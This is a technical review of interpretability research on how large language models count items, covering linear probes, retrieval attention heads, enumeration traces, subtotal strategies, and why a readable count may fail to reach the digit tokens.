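Neighbouring numbers also become harder to tell apart as they grow. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra (2026) found that in two models with about 30 billion parameters, the centroids of neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those of neighbouring small counts. Small counts formed clean, well-separated paths, while large ones were compressed, took up more dimensions and became unstable near the output. Hasani and colleagues saw a similar compression within lists of only nine items.

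Closer centroids make neighbouring counts harder to tell apart unless the activations also vary less around them. Shan and colleagues checked this at the answer position by dividing the spread within each count by the distance between neighbouring centroids. In both models, this relative noise was about eight times higher for counts from 8 to 10 than for counts from 1 to 3. Most of the increase came from the distances, which shrank to 6% of their size at the lower counts in Qwen and 11% in Gemma. The spread fell to 65% of its size at the lower counts in Qwen and rose to 125% in Gemma.

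Attention to a fixed token would produce crowding of about this size. If the signal for n items is 1/(n + 1), the gaps between counts from 8 to 10 are about 8% of those between counts from 1 to 3, by the same measure. Logarithmically spaced counts would give 20%. The agreement is only suggestive, because the answer position contains the output of many heads and feed-forward layers.

Bai and Mehrotra could still recover large counts with a linear probe, even when the model's answer was wrong. A probe can give large weights to a direction in which the counts differ only slightly, as long as little else varies in that direction. The count can therefore remain readable as the centroids get closer together, but a later layer that does not use those weights may fail to distinguish neighbouring counts.

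### Is there a linear count direction?

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum predicts the count over the range tested. Researchers often describe this as evidence of a linear count direction, but the model need not store the count as a distance along a line. If the counts lay at equal steps along a half-circle, the best linear prediction would have an R² of 96/π⁴, or 0.986, almost exactly the figure for characters in a line. The prediction would be least accurate at the two ends, where the curve runs at right angles to the probe's direction and another step barely changes the result. If the counts continued around the circle, the predictions would level off and then fall.

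Ait Hou and colleagues found this kind of levelling off at the answer position of Qwen 2.5 32B. They trained a probe on 320 lists of 3 to 10 common words and tested it on 200 lists of 11 to 15. The average prediction was about 9.9 for every longer length, in all four layers shown, and no prediction rounded to the right number. If each extra word moved the activations by the same amount in the same direction, the predictions should have risen to about 15. The probe did far better in the earlier test that left out only one length, because its training examples included both shorter and longer lists.

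Part of the levelling off may come from how Qwen writes numbers. It uses one token per digit, so the answers 10 to 15 all begin with "1". Of these lengths, only ten appeared in the training lists. Late in the network, the longer lists could resemble lists of ten because they lead to the same next token. This wouldn't easily explain why the predictions also level off at layer 4.

Ait Hou and colleagues report this test only for Qwen 2.5 32B and lists of common words, so other models might behave differently. Together with the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the result suggests that a linear count direction is a local approximation that holds over the range of counts used to fit the probe.

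Shan and colleagues tried to steer each model's count by adding a ridge direction to the last record in ten passages whose three records the model had counted correctly. Gemma's answers never changed. Pushing Qwen towards a higher count changed seven answers, but six of them fell from 3 to 2. Pushing it towards a lower count changed one answer, from 3 to 2.

Hasani and colleagues had more success with differences between averages. To make the third apple in a list act like the sixth, they added the average activation at sixth items minus the average at third items. In layers 21 to 26 of Qwen2.5 7B, these vectors moved the answer towards the intended number for shifts of one to four. Vectors from lists of fruit also worked on lists of animals, with an average accuracy of 68% according to the supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. Difference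 vectors may have worked better because each joins two particular points on the curve, whereas a single ridge direction has to fit all of them. But the studies also used different models, and short lists are much easier to count than records scattered through 10,000 tokens.

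## How the total is gathered, in one pass or item by item

The model produces the first digit of its answer at the answer position, so a running count at the last item helps only if attention carries it there. When the model answers directly, it has to gather the information from all the items in a single pass. If it writes the items out first, it can look them up one at a time. Shan and colleagues compared these methods in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using passages of about 10,000 tokens with one to ten city records.

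### Heads that read many records at once

Some heads at the answer position put much of their attention on the records. To find them, the researchers gave each head a broad-retrieval score:

B = M · exp(H) / N, where H = −Σ p(j) · ln p(j)

Here N is the number of records, M is the total attention the head gives them, and p(j) is record j's share of M. The term exp(H) is the effective number of records the head reads. It equals N if all records get equal attention and 1 if one record gets all of it.

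Suppose a passage has four records and a head gives them 60% of its attention in total. The score depends on how the head divides that 60% among them.

| Attention to the four records | Effective number | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 30%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 3.5 | 0.52 |
| 30%, 30%, 0%, 0% | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 60%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1.0 | 0.15 |

A head's coverage is its effective number divided by N. Average coverage was 81% for the 32 highest-scoring of Qwen's 1,152 heads. In Gemma, only 56 heads can attend to the whole passage, and the six highest-scoring of these averaged 80%. A head that attends equally to eight of ten records and not at all to the other two has 80% coverage, but a head that attends unevenly to all ten can have the same coverage. The average therefore can't show whether the heads miss any records. Heads also differ in which parts of the passage they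 attend to most, so one head may pick up a record that another misses.

### From the records to the answer

Shan and colleagues divide direct counting into three stages, which they call form, retrieve and consolidate. Early layers form representations of the records, heads in later layers retrieve them, and the last layers consolidate the total at the answer position. The researchers tested each stage with a different intervention.

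For the first stage, they replaced the records with ordinary text of the same length. They then restored the original activations at the record positions, one layer at a time, and measured how much closer the model's expected answer came to the true count. They also put the altered text's activations into the original run. Patches after layer 1 changed the error by 47% to 50% of the true count. The effect fell below 5% after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma.

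Activations at layer 1 contain little more than the words themselves, so restoring them is almost the same as putting the records back into the text. The large effect there doesn't mean a count has already formed. The layer where the effect disappears is more informative, because by then the model no longer needs to read the records.

Shan and colleagues' probes predicted the running index from the last token of each record, but restoring only that token changed the error by at most 1.5 percentage points. Whatever the probes detect there isn't enough on its own to repair the answer.

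To test retrieval, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the broad-retrieval heads at the answer position in 100 passages with one to five records. This changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count in Qwen (about two for a passage with four records) and 24.7% in Gemma. Zeroing random heads from the same layers changed it by 4.0% and 6.0%. Zeroing the broad-retrieval heads also made 67.5% of Qwen's correct answers and 33.3% of Gemma's wrong, compared with 8.8% and 12.5% for random heads.

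In Qwen, the order of the layers fits this account. The retrieval heads are mainly in layers 22 to 29, and the record positions stop mattering at about the layer where those heads begin to read them. In Gemma, the best heads are in layers 30 to 36, long after patches at the records have lost their effect. Gemma's later layers reuse keys and values from layer 24 or earlier, so these heads read the records as they were in an earlier layer, but this still leaves a gap of several layers. Some of the information may already have moved to other tokens. Ablation can't rule this out, because it removes everything a head contributes, including what it reads from tokens outside the records.

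To study consolidation, Shan and colleagues copied the activations at the answer position between prompts with different counts. At the last layer, the answer matched the source prompt's count in 23 of 24 pairs in Qwen and all 26 in Gemma. A patch at that layer always transfers the first token of the answer, so this result is little evidence of how the model forms the total.

A more selective test first restored the records in the altered text, then removed three count-related directions from the activations. Removing these directions from the output of a few retrieval heads raised the error by 12.6 percentage points in Qwen and 9.8 in Gemma, compared with removing equally large components in other directions. Removing them at the answer position raised it by 53.9 and 52.0 points. The total therefore depends heavily on these directions at the answer position, but much of the information may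 arrive there through other heads.

Dai and Fan found the same order of events in a different model and task. They gave the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B a list of ten identical symbols and patched in activations from lists of other lengths. Patches at the symbols had a strong effect around layer 31, whereas patches at the last token of the prompt worked only around layer 51. Because the lists differed in length, Dai and Fan had to interpolate between activations. Interpolation disturbs any exact count at individual symbols but preserves gradual progress along the list.

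### Choosing what to count

When a passage mentions several kinds of thing, the model must also leave out those it wasn't asked about. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied how Llama 3.3 70B selects items by category. In one prompt, the model has to name the fruit in a list containing a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen. At the last token, certain heads in the middle layers attend mainly to "peach".

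In these filter heads, the query encodes the category to look for, and the keys encode what each item is. To test this, the researchers copied the heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit into one that asked for a vehicle from a different list. The model then chose the fruit in the new list in 86% of the tests. Adding the queries for two categories to make the model look for an item of either kind worked 65% of the time. The method almost never worked for rhymes (4%), so these heads seem to filter by meaning.

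If the question comes before the list, the model can instead mark each matching item as it reads. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations at each item with those for the same word in a neutral text, which would erase any mark. The model's accuracy at picking out one item fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. Shan and colleagues' prompts describe the records both before and after the passage, so their models could have used either method.

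Counting depends much less on filter heads than selecting does. On prompts that Llama had answered correctly, ablating 79 filter heads reduced its accuracy at picking out one item to 22.5%. Ablating the 64 heads identified on the counting task reduced counting accuracy only to 89.8%, compared with 99.2% when random heads were ablated. One likely reason is that attention averages its inputs, so a head's output may be much the same for three vehicles as for two. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that counting needs additional components to aggregate information, but they have not identified them.

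Filtering makes direct counting hard even with few items. When Shan and colleagues mixed city and flower records in ten-record passages and asked for the number of one kind, both models were right about a third of the time. Ablating broad-retrieval heads lowered accuracy further in some tests, but the effect was less consistent than in the main experiment, and accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

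### Where a single pass loses items

A model may let some items influence its answer much more than others. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, measured this in seven models with a task from research on human and animal decision-making. The models saw one letter per conversational turn and then had to say which of two letters had appeared more often. In the main condition there were 40 letters, and the two totals differed by about four. The researchers then fitted

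y = b + Σ w(i) · x(i)

where y is the model's final preference for one letter over the other, and x(i) is 1 if the letter at position i is the first target and −1 if it is the second. The weight w(i) measures that position's influence on the answer. To find the more frequent letter reliably, a model has to give every position the same weight.

When the models answered directly, the last letters in the sequence influenced the answer most, the first letters had some influence, and the middle had very little. On average, the models were about as accurate as an uninformed guess. Longer sequences were harder, even though the difference between the two totals was larger. When models played ten games in one conversation and learned after each whether they had been right, they became more confident but less accurate, and their bias towards recent letters grew.

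The one-letter-per-turn format may encourage this bias more than an ordinary list would. For lists of repeated words, Venkatesh found no sign that attention collapses onto a few positions when a model miscounts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the entropy of attention over the words was 2.17 in the condition where the model failed and 2.13 in a comparable one where it succeeded. The other four models showed equally small differences. For a list of ten words, an entropy of 2.17 would be equivalent to attention spread evenly over almost nine of them.

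This makes a general collapse of attention unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a failure of retrieval. The figures are averages over all layers, so a problem in a few important heads could go undetected. They also measure only how attention is divided within the list, while the start-token method of counting depends on how attention is divided between the list and one fixed token. Venkatesh found that the first token of the text received the most attention at every layer, but the entropy over the words doesn't measure how that token's share changes with the count.

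Even if the heads reach every record, the representations they read overlap, as the nearest-centroid classification of individual records showed. Using the same method, Shan and colleagues identified the total at the answer position 67% of the time in Qwen and 58% in Gemma. Accuracy fell to 50% and 43% when they applied the same classifiers to passages about flowers instead of cities. In direct answers, how the model represents the total therefore depends partly on what it is counting.

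Larger totals are also harder to tell apart. Shan and colleagues suspect that broad retrieval accumulates noise from each additional record, but crowding among larger totals explains most of the increase in relative noise that they measured. In either case, a small error can change the answer from 9 to 10.

### Looking up one record at a time

When the models list the records one by one, they can search the passage again for each item. Just before a new item, some attention heads focus on the record the model is about to write. Shan and colleagues call this targeted retrieval and score a head by the fraction of its attention that goes to that next record. In one Qwen trace, just before the model wrote each of the third, fourth and fifth records, about 90% of one head's attention to the ten records went to the record about to be written.

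The activations at the written items can also separate far more cleanly than those in the passage. In 30 Qwen passages with ten records, nearest-centroid accuracy was 98% at the items in the trace and 46% at the records in the direct-answering runs, but the researchers had selected traces that were correct, complete and consecutively numbered. In all the traces they could parse, including those of passages with fewer records, accuracy was 59% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma. Written numbers may explain some of the clean separation, because a classifier can recognise the seventh item more easily if the model has just written "7".

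Ablation confirms that the models need targeted retrieval, though the tests covered only ten transitions per model. With 128 heads ablated, Qwen failed to write the right next item 60 percentage points more often, and with six ablated, Gemma failed 80 points more often. Ablating random heads from the same layers raised the failure rates by 10 and 6.7 points, respectively. Ablating a single head in layer 30 of Gemma reduced its accuracy from eight in ten to one in ten. Qwen still wrote the right item at least nine times out of ten with 64 heads ablated, possibly because other heads compensated.

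The effect on the final count is less specific. Both models always failed after the ablation, but random ablation also increased failures by 36.7 points in Qwen and 56.7 in Gemma. The heads stayed off for the rest of the trace, so the damage may have come from many later steps.

### What tells the model where to continue

An enumeration goes wrong if the model skips or repeats a record. To find out how the model keeps track of its progress, Shan and colleagues used traces without numbers. They copied the activations at one written item over those at the item before it. For example, when a trace had just listed the third city, they replaced the activations there with those from the fourth. The model would normally write the fourth city next, but if the activations carried its progress, it should skip to the fifth.

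After the patch, Qwen skipped as expected in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers copied an item's own activations back instead, Qwen never skipped and Gemma skipped in two trials. After a successful skip, the next item was also the expected one in all 24 cases for Qwen and 20 of 21 for Gemma, without another patch. Ordinary bulleted lists written with reasoning mode off gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on that mode.

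Patching in the other direction made the models repeat an item they had just written, in 29 trials for Qwen and 22 for Gemma. Qwen's reasoning traces then continued correctly in only five of those trials, compared with 18 for Gemma. Shan and colleagues suggest that a repeated item may prompt Qwen to check its work or start again.

They call the patched activations counter states, but the model could produce these results without keeping a count. The activations at "Seoul" also contain the name of the city, so the model could look for the record that follows Seoul in the passage. The patches moved the city's identity together with any count, so they show that the activations determine where the model continues, but not that it keeps a numerical counter.

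The final answer comes mostly from the written trace. When Shan and colleagues erased the activations at the original records but left a complete trace in place, accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Erasing the trace instead reduced it to 1% and 15%. The model can copy the last number if the trace is a numbered list. Otherwise it still has to count, but the items are now close together in a regular format instead of scattered through 10,000 tokens.

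Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in their letter task. With reasoning, all positions had nearly equal influence, but attention from the answer position to the original letters was still strongest for the first and last ones. In the traces they examined, the models went through the letters again, wrote down intermediate counts and then attended to those counts when answering. The number of reasoning tokens grew mainly with the number of letters and much less with the difficulty of the decision. The researchers infer that models construct a count when they reason that they lack when they answer directly. However, the measurements of answers, attention and written text don't rule out that some form of the count was already present but unused.

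### Two small models trained from scratch

The pretrained models had been trained on enormous amounts of text, so Shan and colleagues also trained two small transformers from scratch, each with four layers and about 12.7 million parameters. Each model had to count all occurrences of three given characters among 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare. One gave the total directly, while the other first wrote out every matching character without numbering it. Totals ranged from 1 to 10, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

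The enumerating model, which wrote the characters out, reached 95% accuracy, while the direct model levelled off at 21%. Broad-retrieval heads appeared in the direct model's first layer, and targeted-retrieval heads appeared in the enumerating model's last layer. Ablating the four best broad-retrieval heads reduced the direct model's accuracy to 7%, but control ablations also reduced it, to 15% on average.

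Early in training, the researchers could read the total perfectly from the enumerating model's activations if they gave it a correct trace. When the model had to write its own trace, only 12% of its answers were right. It seems to have learned to get the total from a correct trace before it learned to write one reliably.

This model enumerated accurately without cleanly separated states for the running index. A classifier could identify the index from the written characters only 15% to 34% of the time, depending on the layer, yet the final count was almost always right. Clean intermediate counts may still help a large model. The comparison is limited because Shan and colleagues trained only one model of each type, and because enumeration gives a model more training targets and more computation per answer.

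### How small failures add up

Enumeration replaces one difficult estimate with a series of easier steps. Shan and colleagues fitted a formula to accuracy after reasoning. If each step fails 2% of the time and nothing else goes wrong, the formula gives an accuracy of 90% for five items, 82% for ten and 67% for twenty. To get twenty items right 95% of the time, a model could fail at only about one step in 390. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a model that misses one record and lists another twice still gets the right total.

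Shan and colleagues estimated how the failure rate per step depends on the length of the passage. A straight line predicted accuracy at held-out lengths better than a logarithmic curve did in 11 of the 12 groups of models. But a line fitted to passages of up to 20,000 tokens was typically off by 44 percentage points when predicting Qwen3-32B's accuracy on longer ones. A low failure rate on short passages is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will enumerate much longer ones.

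### Counting a long list in parts

A model can count a few items at a time and write down only the subtotals, which falls between answering directly and enumerating every item. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) divided lists of repeated words with vertical bars and asked models to report the number of items in each part, then add up the subtotals. The parts contained six to nine items for the open-weight models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

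The table compares this method with three alternatives. "Steps" means that the prompt asked for intermediate steps before the total.

| Model | Items | Plain list, total only | Plain list, steps | Divided list, total only | Divided list, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–30 | 13% | 11% | 13% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21–30 | 49% | 34% | 5% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21–30 | 70% | 50% | 5% | 85% |
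| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

For the open-weight models and GPT-4o, dividing the list helped only if the model also wrote the subtotals. Writing out steps without dividing the list did little for a plain list of identical words, probably because it lacks markers the model can use to look up a position, such as a vertical bar and a label like "part 2".

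The bars can even cause errors when the model must give the total at once. Hasani and colleagues used CountScope, which reads a number from the activations at an item, and found that the count restarts after each bar. Without written subtotals, a model may answer with the largest count instead of the sum. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 43.6% of Llama's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen's equalled the size of the largest part.

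Interventions in Qwen2.5 7B support this account of how the subtotals reach the answer. When the model writes a subtotal, it attends most to the last item and last comma of the relevant part. Setting the activations there to zero sharply lowered the probability of the correct subtotal. Blocking individual attention heads had the largest effect in layer 22, where one head mattered most for the subtotals and another for the final sum.

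The researchers also exchanged activations between two responses after the model had written its subtotals. Suppose one response contains the subtotals 7, 4 and 8, totaling 19, and the other contains 5, 6 and 3, totaling 14. Exchanging the activations around the second subtotal should change the totals to 21 and 12, even though the written numbers stay the same. The average log probability of the original total fell from almost 0 to about −8.4, and that of the expected new total rose from −10.2 to −2.9. A log probability of −2.9 is a probability of only about 5%, so the exchange disrupted the old sum more reliably than it produced the new one.

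Most remaining mistakes came from counting the parts. Llama 3 added its subtotals correctly 96% of the time, but the subtotals were right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy with this method fell from 84% for lists of 11 to 20 items to 26% for lists of 41 to 50. Longer lists have more parts to get wrong, but that explains only some of the decline. The shorter lists had about two parts and the longer ones about six, which implies a success rate per part of roughly 92% and 80%. If the model counted every part independently, that rate should stay the same. Perhaps the model has more trouble finding the right part when there are more of them.

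Hasani and colleagues attribute the limit on direct counting to the number of layers, noting that their deepest open-weight model, Gemma 3 27B, was also the most accurate. Gemma has 62 layers, compared with 32 for Llama and 28 for Qwen, but Gemma also has more than three times as many parameters as either. Depth probably doesn't explain the difference between Llama and Qwen. Llama has only four more layers, yet on plain lists of 11 to 20 items it was right 80% of the time and Qwen 38%.

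A model's depth can affect its counting without setting a fixed limit on the number of items. If a subtotal becomes available only in layer 22 of 28, the model has six layers left to add it to others. If the model writes the subtotal down, the subtotal enters the next pass at the first layer, so all 28 layers are available for the addition.

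## Why a readable count may not reach the digit tokens

Once the total has reached the answer position, the output layer still has to give the matching digit the highest score. Garcia argues that direct counting fails at this step. The main evidence is the Qwen3-8B result described earlier, in which a probe at the answer position is nearly always right but the highest-scoring digit is right only 13.7% of the time, little better than guessing among nine digits. In Garcia's account, the model has counted correctly, but its activations hold the count along a direction that does not affect the scores computed from the digit rows.

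### A count at right angles to the digits

Suppose each extra item moves the final vector a distance d along a direction u. The score of digit k, whose row is r(k), then changes by

d · ‖r(k)‖ · cos(u, r(k))

If the cosine is zero, the count can rise from 2 to 9 without changing the score at all.

Garcia trained a ridge probe at every layer and compared its weight vector with the rows for the number tokens. The absolute cosine similarity averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032 at any layer. For probes at the answer position, it was at most 0.014. The overall average is close to the 0.012 expected of random directions, and in a permutation test the count probes were not significantly closer to these rows than expected by chance (p = 0.79). The values were similarly small for Pythia-410M, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B.

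Small cosines are not inevitable in a space of 4,096 dimensions, because the model aligns some of its activations with the tokens that express them. A probe that Garcia trained to predict the token the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115 with the output rows, compared with 0.035 for the count probe in the same test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, probes for the answer had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48 with the rows for the letters A to D.

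The logit lens gives similar results. Applied to the average over all mentions of the animal, it produced the right number at most 23.4% of the time, although a probe can read the count from the same average almost perfectly. At the answer position, its accuracy rose to 41.6% at layer 26 and ended at 38.6%. The 13.7% figure came from different prompts. Garcia infers that the later layers only partly convert the count into a form the output layer can use.

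Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues reached the same diagnosis in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop. They followed the count from input to output and found that it stays linearly readable through the last layer, but in directions orthogonal to those of the digit tokens. They then retrained the output layer with a small correction based on a probe. This changed about 0.001% of the parameters and improved single-digit counting by up to 80% across six models, without harming their general abilities.

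### How training could leave the rows misaligned

Garcia's explanation starts from how training changes a row. For row r(k), the gradient of the usual training loss is the average of

[p(k) − y(k)] · h

where h is the final vector, p(k) is the probability the model gave to digit k, and y(k) is 1 if k was the next token and 0 otherwise. Training moves the row against this gradient, towards the vectors that come before a "3" and away from those where the model wrongly expected one. Most digits in ordinary text belong to dates, ordinals and numbered lists, where the preceding vector has no reason to carry a count of items. Garcia argues that the rows learn these contexts and end up perpendicular to the count. The gradient along the count direction is then close to zero, so they stay there.

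The last step of this argument is too strong. The gradient along the count direction u is the average of [p(k) − y(k)] · (h · u). It can be far from zero even when the row is perpendicular to u, because it depends on whether the model's errors on digit k vary with the count. They do vary on prompts where the model miscounts, so training on those prompts pushes the row towards the count. If the rows still don't move, it is probably because such prompts are rare.

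An experiment supports this weaker version. Garcia trained the digit rows for 3,000 steps on sums such as "3+4=7". The cosine with the count probe changed by only 0.0009, and counting accuracy fell from 24.5% to 18.0%. Training on counting prompts instead raised the cosine from 0.0074 to 0.0280 and accuracy to 51.5%. The rows apparently have to be trained on counts, not just on more digits. But the same result weakens the argument from cosines, since accuracy doubled while the cosine stayed below 0.032, the value Garcia describes as nearly orthogonal.

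In a blog post, Garcia also suggests a connection with a bottleneck that Godey and Artzi (2026) describe in *Lost in Backpropagation*. During training, the error signal has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and it must pass back through the output layer into a vector with far fewer entries. Godey and Artzi found that this step removes 95% to 99% of the signal's size. The network might therefore learn to write the count in a direction that the output layer never learns to read.

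This loss probably doesn't explain the digit rows. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) trained models by narrowing only the signal sent back into the transformer, while giving the output layer its normal update. The experiments did not establish that the bottleneck is harmful. Murugan points out that the part of the signal that doesn't reach the hidden vector still trains the output layer. The digit rows belong to that layer, so the bottleneck does not prevent them from learning the count.

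### What retraining changes, and under which test

If the digit rows are the problem, changing only those rows should help. Garcia tested several changes to Qwen3-8B under three protocols. In the digits-only protocol, the answer is whichever of the tokens 1 to 9 scores highest at the answer position. In the any-token protocol, the correct digit must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. In free generation, the model writes normally and Garcia takes the first integer in its output as the answer.

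| Change to the model | Digits only | Any token | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention queries and values retrained | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| Probe's digit forced to win | 98.7% | – | 72.4% |

The nine digit rows contain 36,864 weights, a tiny part of the model. Retraining them also raised digits-only accuracy from 49.3% to 98.0% on counting the letters in a word and from 57.7% to 99.2% on finding the length of a list. The gain on entity counting varied in other models. Mistral-7B reached 92.0% on an older set of prompts, and Pythia-410M reached only 31.4%.

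In one test of free generation, the model with the retrained rows never wrote a digit among its first eight tokens on any of 2,000 prompts. The unmodified model answered 25.5% of those prompts correctly, so the new rows made ordinary use worse. The 60.3% in the any-token column comes from a separate version that Garcia trained to outscore the best non-digit token.

Row length explains part of the difference between protocols. Digit rows in Qwen3-8B are shorter than average (1.46 compared with 1.64), which puts digits at a disadvantage against spaces, newlines and punctuation. Garcia tripled the length of the digit rows without changing their directions, which can raise a digit's score above those of other tokens but doesn't change which digit scores highest. Any-token accuracy rose from 0% to 26.5%, almost exactly the digits-only accuracy on the same prompts.

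The attention retraining used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices to each weight matrix it is applied to. Garcia applied it to the query and value matrices in all 36 layers and trained 7.67 million new parameters for 200 steps. The digit rows did not change. The 83.1% is the average of five runs on a mixture of tasks. On entity counting alone, three runs scored between 94.5% and 97.0%.

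These protocols also affect how to interpret the 13.7%. At the answer position, the unmodified model usually does not write a digit next. It may instead begin with "Let's see, I need to count" or, in the chat format, with the marker that opens a reasoning trace. On all 600 prompts that Garcia checked, a non-digit token had the highest score, and the nine digits typically had a combined probability of at most 1.5%. The digits-only protocol therefore ranks the digits before the model would write one, and the top-ranked digit may differ from the one it would write two or three tokens later.

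Other results for the unmodified model suggest that the format of the prompt and answer matters. Its accuracy in free generation ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on how Garcia wrapped the prompt and how many tokens the model could write. In the benchmark by Shan and colleagues, where the same model writes "Total:" before the number, it averaged 45% when answering directly, even though the passages were longer.

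### A readout that needs only one direction

A small example shows what the digit rows would need in order to express a count. Suppose the final vector contains a number c that is close to the count, and the output layer gives digit k the score

s(k) = k · c − k²/2

For c = 3.2, the scores of the digits 1 to 5 are 2.7, 4.4, 5.1, 4.8 and 3.5, so "3" wins. The rule always selects the nearest integer, because s(k) equals c²/2 − (c − k)²/2, and c²/2 is the same for every digit. The difference between neighbours is

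s(k + 1) − s(k) = c − (k + ½)

so the winner changes from 3 to 4 exactly when c passes 3.5. This is the rounding that Shan and colleagues assume in their formula for direct answers.

One count axis is enough for all nine digits, because the row for digit k needs only a component of size k along that axis and a constant of −k²/2. If the output layer has no bias terms, any feature that has the same value on every prompt can supply the constant.

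Subtracting 5c from every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the same digit still scores highest. The row for "5" is now exactly perpendicular to the count axis, yet the model still answers "5" whenever five is correct. Dividing every score by 100 doesn't change which digit scores highest either, even if the rest of each row is so large that all the cosines become tiny. The output layer's choice of digit depends on how the rows differ along the count axis and on whether anything else in the vector outweighs those differences, so neither the average cosine nor the largest one can show whether it selects the right digit.

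The digit rows are similar, so a small error elsewhere in the vector can reverse the order of two neighbouring digits. Garcia reports an average cosine of 0.735 between the digit rows, and Ait Hou and colleagues report 0.865 between the rows for "1" and "2". Garcia concludes that one count direction would raise all the digit scores together, but a shared rise does not change which digit scores highest. Two rows of equal length with a cosine of 0.865 still differ by a vector about half as long as either row, which is large enough to tell them apart.

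The example proves that such a readout is possible, but not that Qwen3-8B has one. Researchers could test this by subtracting the average digit row from each digit row and comparing the model's representation of the count with the differences that remain. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for arithmetic in Gemma 4 12B. They first found 22 directions in layer 43 of 48 that together control the answer. Swapping the activations along these directions between two sums usually swaps the answers. The ten centred digit rows span nine dimensions, and their overlap with the 22 directions was about 40 times what would be expected by chance.

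Even so, the overlap made up only about a tenth of the 22-dimensional set. Removing it cut the exchange's success rate on written additions from 83% to less than 1%. A geometrically small overlap can therefore account for nearly all the control over the answer.

Juan and colleagues also found that the remaining 13 directions carried the number, even though they had almost no effect on the digit the model was writing. When two answers shared a first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping the activations in these directions changed the second digit as intended in 77.6% of cases. At the next step, attention had retrieved the number from these directions, and later layers had turned it into a digit score. Similarly, a count at right angles to the digit rows in layer 2 of Qwen3-8B can still change direction in the more than 30 layers that follow.

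### What a probe's weights point at

The cosines have another weakness. A probe's weights show how to compute the count from the activations, but they don't necessarily point in the direction the activations move when the count changes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) is the usual reference for this problem, which first attracted attention in brain imaging.

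An output row's score can depend on the count even when the row has a cosine of zero with a probe that recovers the count. Suppose one activation entry is c + s, where c is the count and s is unrelated variation, and a second entry is s/10. A probe with weights (1, −10) recovers the count perfectly, because subtracting ten times the second entry from the first removes s. An output row of (1, 0.1) is perpendicular to those weights, since 1 × 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. Its score still rises by one point for every extra item, because an extra item changes only the first entry. The score also varies with s, so it is a noisy measure of the count.

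For a probe that separates two classes, the relation is approximately

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ m

where m is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ describes how the activations vary within a class, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this family to compare probes with steering vectors. When λ is large, w points along m. When λ is small, the probe gives more weight to directions with little unrelated variation, and w can turn far away from m. Ridge regression on counts behaves in much the same way.

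The difference is large in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the direction in which the activations differed was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The direction of the activation difference matched the difference between class averages almost perfectly, at 0.99. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank conflicting instructions, compared three methods that separated the same classes equally well. The average cosines between their directions were 0.022, 0.069 and 0.296.

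Garcia anticipated the objection and repeated the comparison with four kinds of direction in layers 31 to 35 of Qwen3-8B. The cosine with the digit rows was 0.011 for ridge regression, 0.016 for linear discriminant analysis (a classifier that also adjusts for variation within classes), 0.038 for the difference between averages, and 0.040 for the main direction of variation in a principal component analysis. The last two are more relevant to how the activations move, and their cosines are about three times the random average of 0.013, although Garcia counts all four as near random.

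It is hard to say how much that means. The cosine between two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so 0.038 is 2.4 standard deviations from zero. But the digit rows are so similar to each other that their cosines are not independent tests, and a chance result is more plausible than the number of rows suggests. The values are also only a third of the 0.115 for tokens the model is about to write.

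The same caution applies to Garcia's claim that the misalignment becomes sharper in the larger Qwen3-14B. The cosine there was 0.006, about half the random average, but if the digit rows were nearly identical, a random direction would give a value that small about a third of the time.

An intervention by Ait Hou and colleagues is consistent with the geometric evidence. They changed the activations in Qwen 2.5 32B so that a probe would read the correct count, but this did not correct the model's answers. Adding a multiple of the difference between the average activations for the correct and the wrong count corrected up to about a third of the errors at odd lengths, but it also made some correct answers wrong. The model's answers seem to depend more on the difference between the averages than on the probe's direction.

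### What the repairs prove

Retraining the digit rows amounts to fitting a new nine-output classifier to the final vector. Garcia trained this classifier on several hundred prompts with known counts. If it succeeds, the final vector contains the count in a linearly readable form, which a probe can also show. It also means the original rows didn't make full use of that information. Success wouldn't show why, because new rows could also learn to compensate for a wrong digit that a late layer had written.

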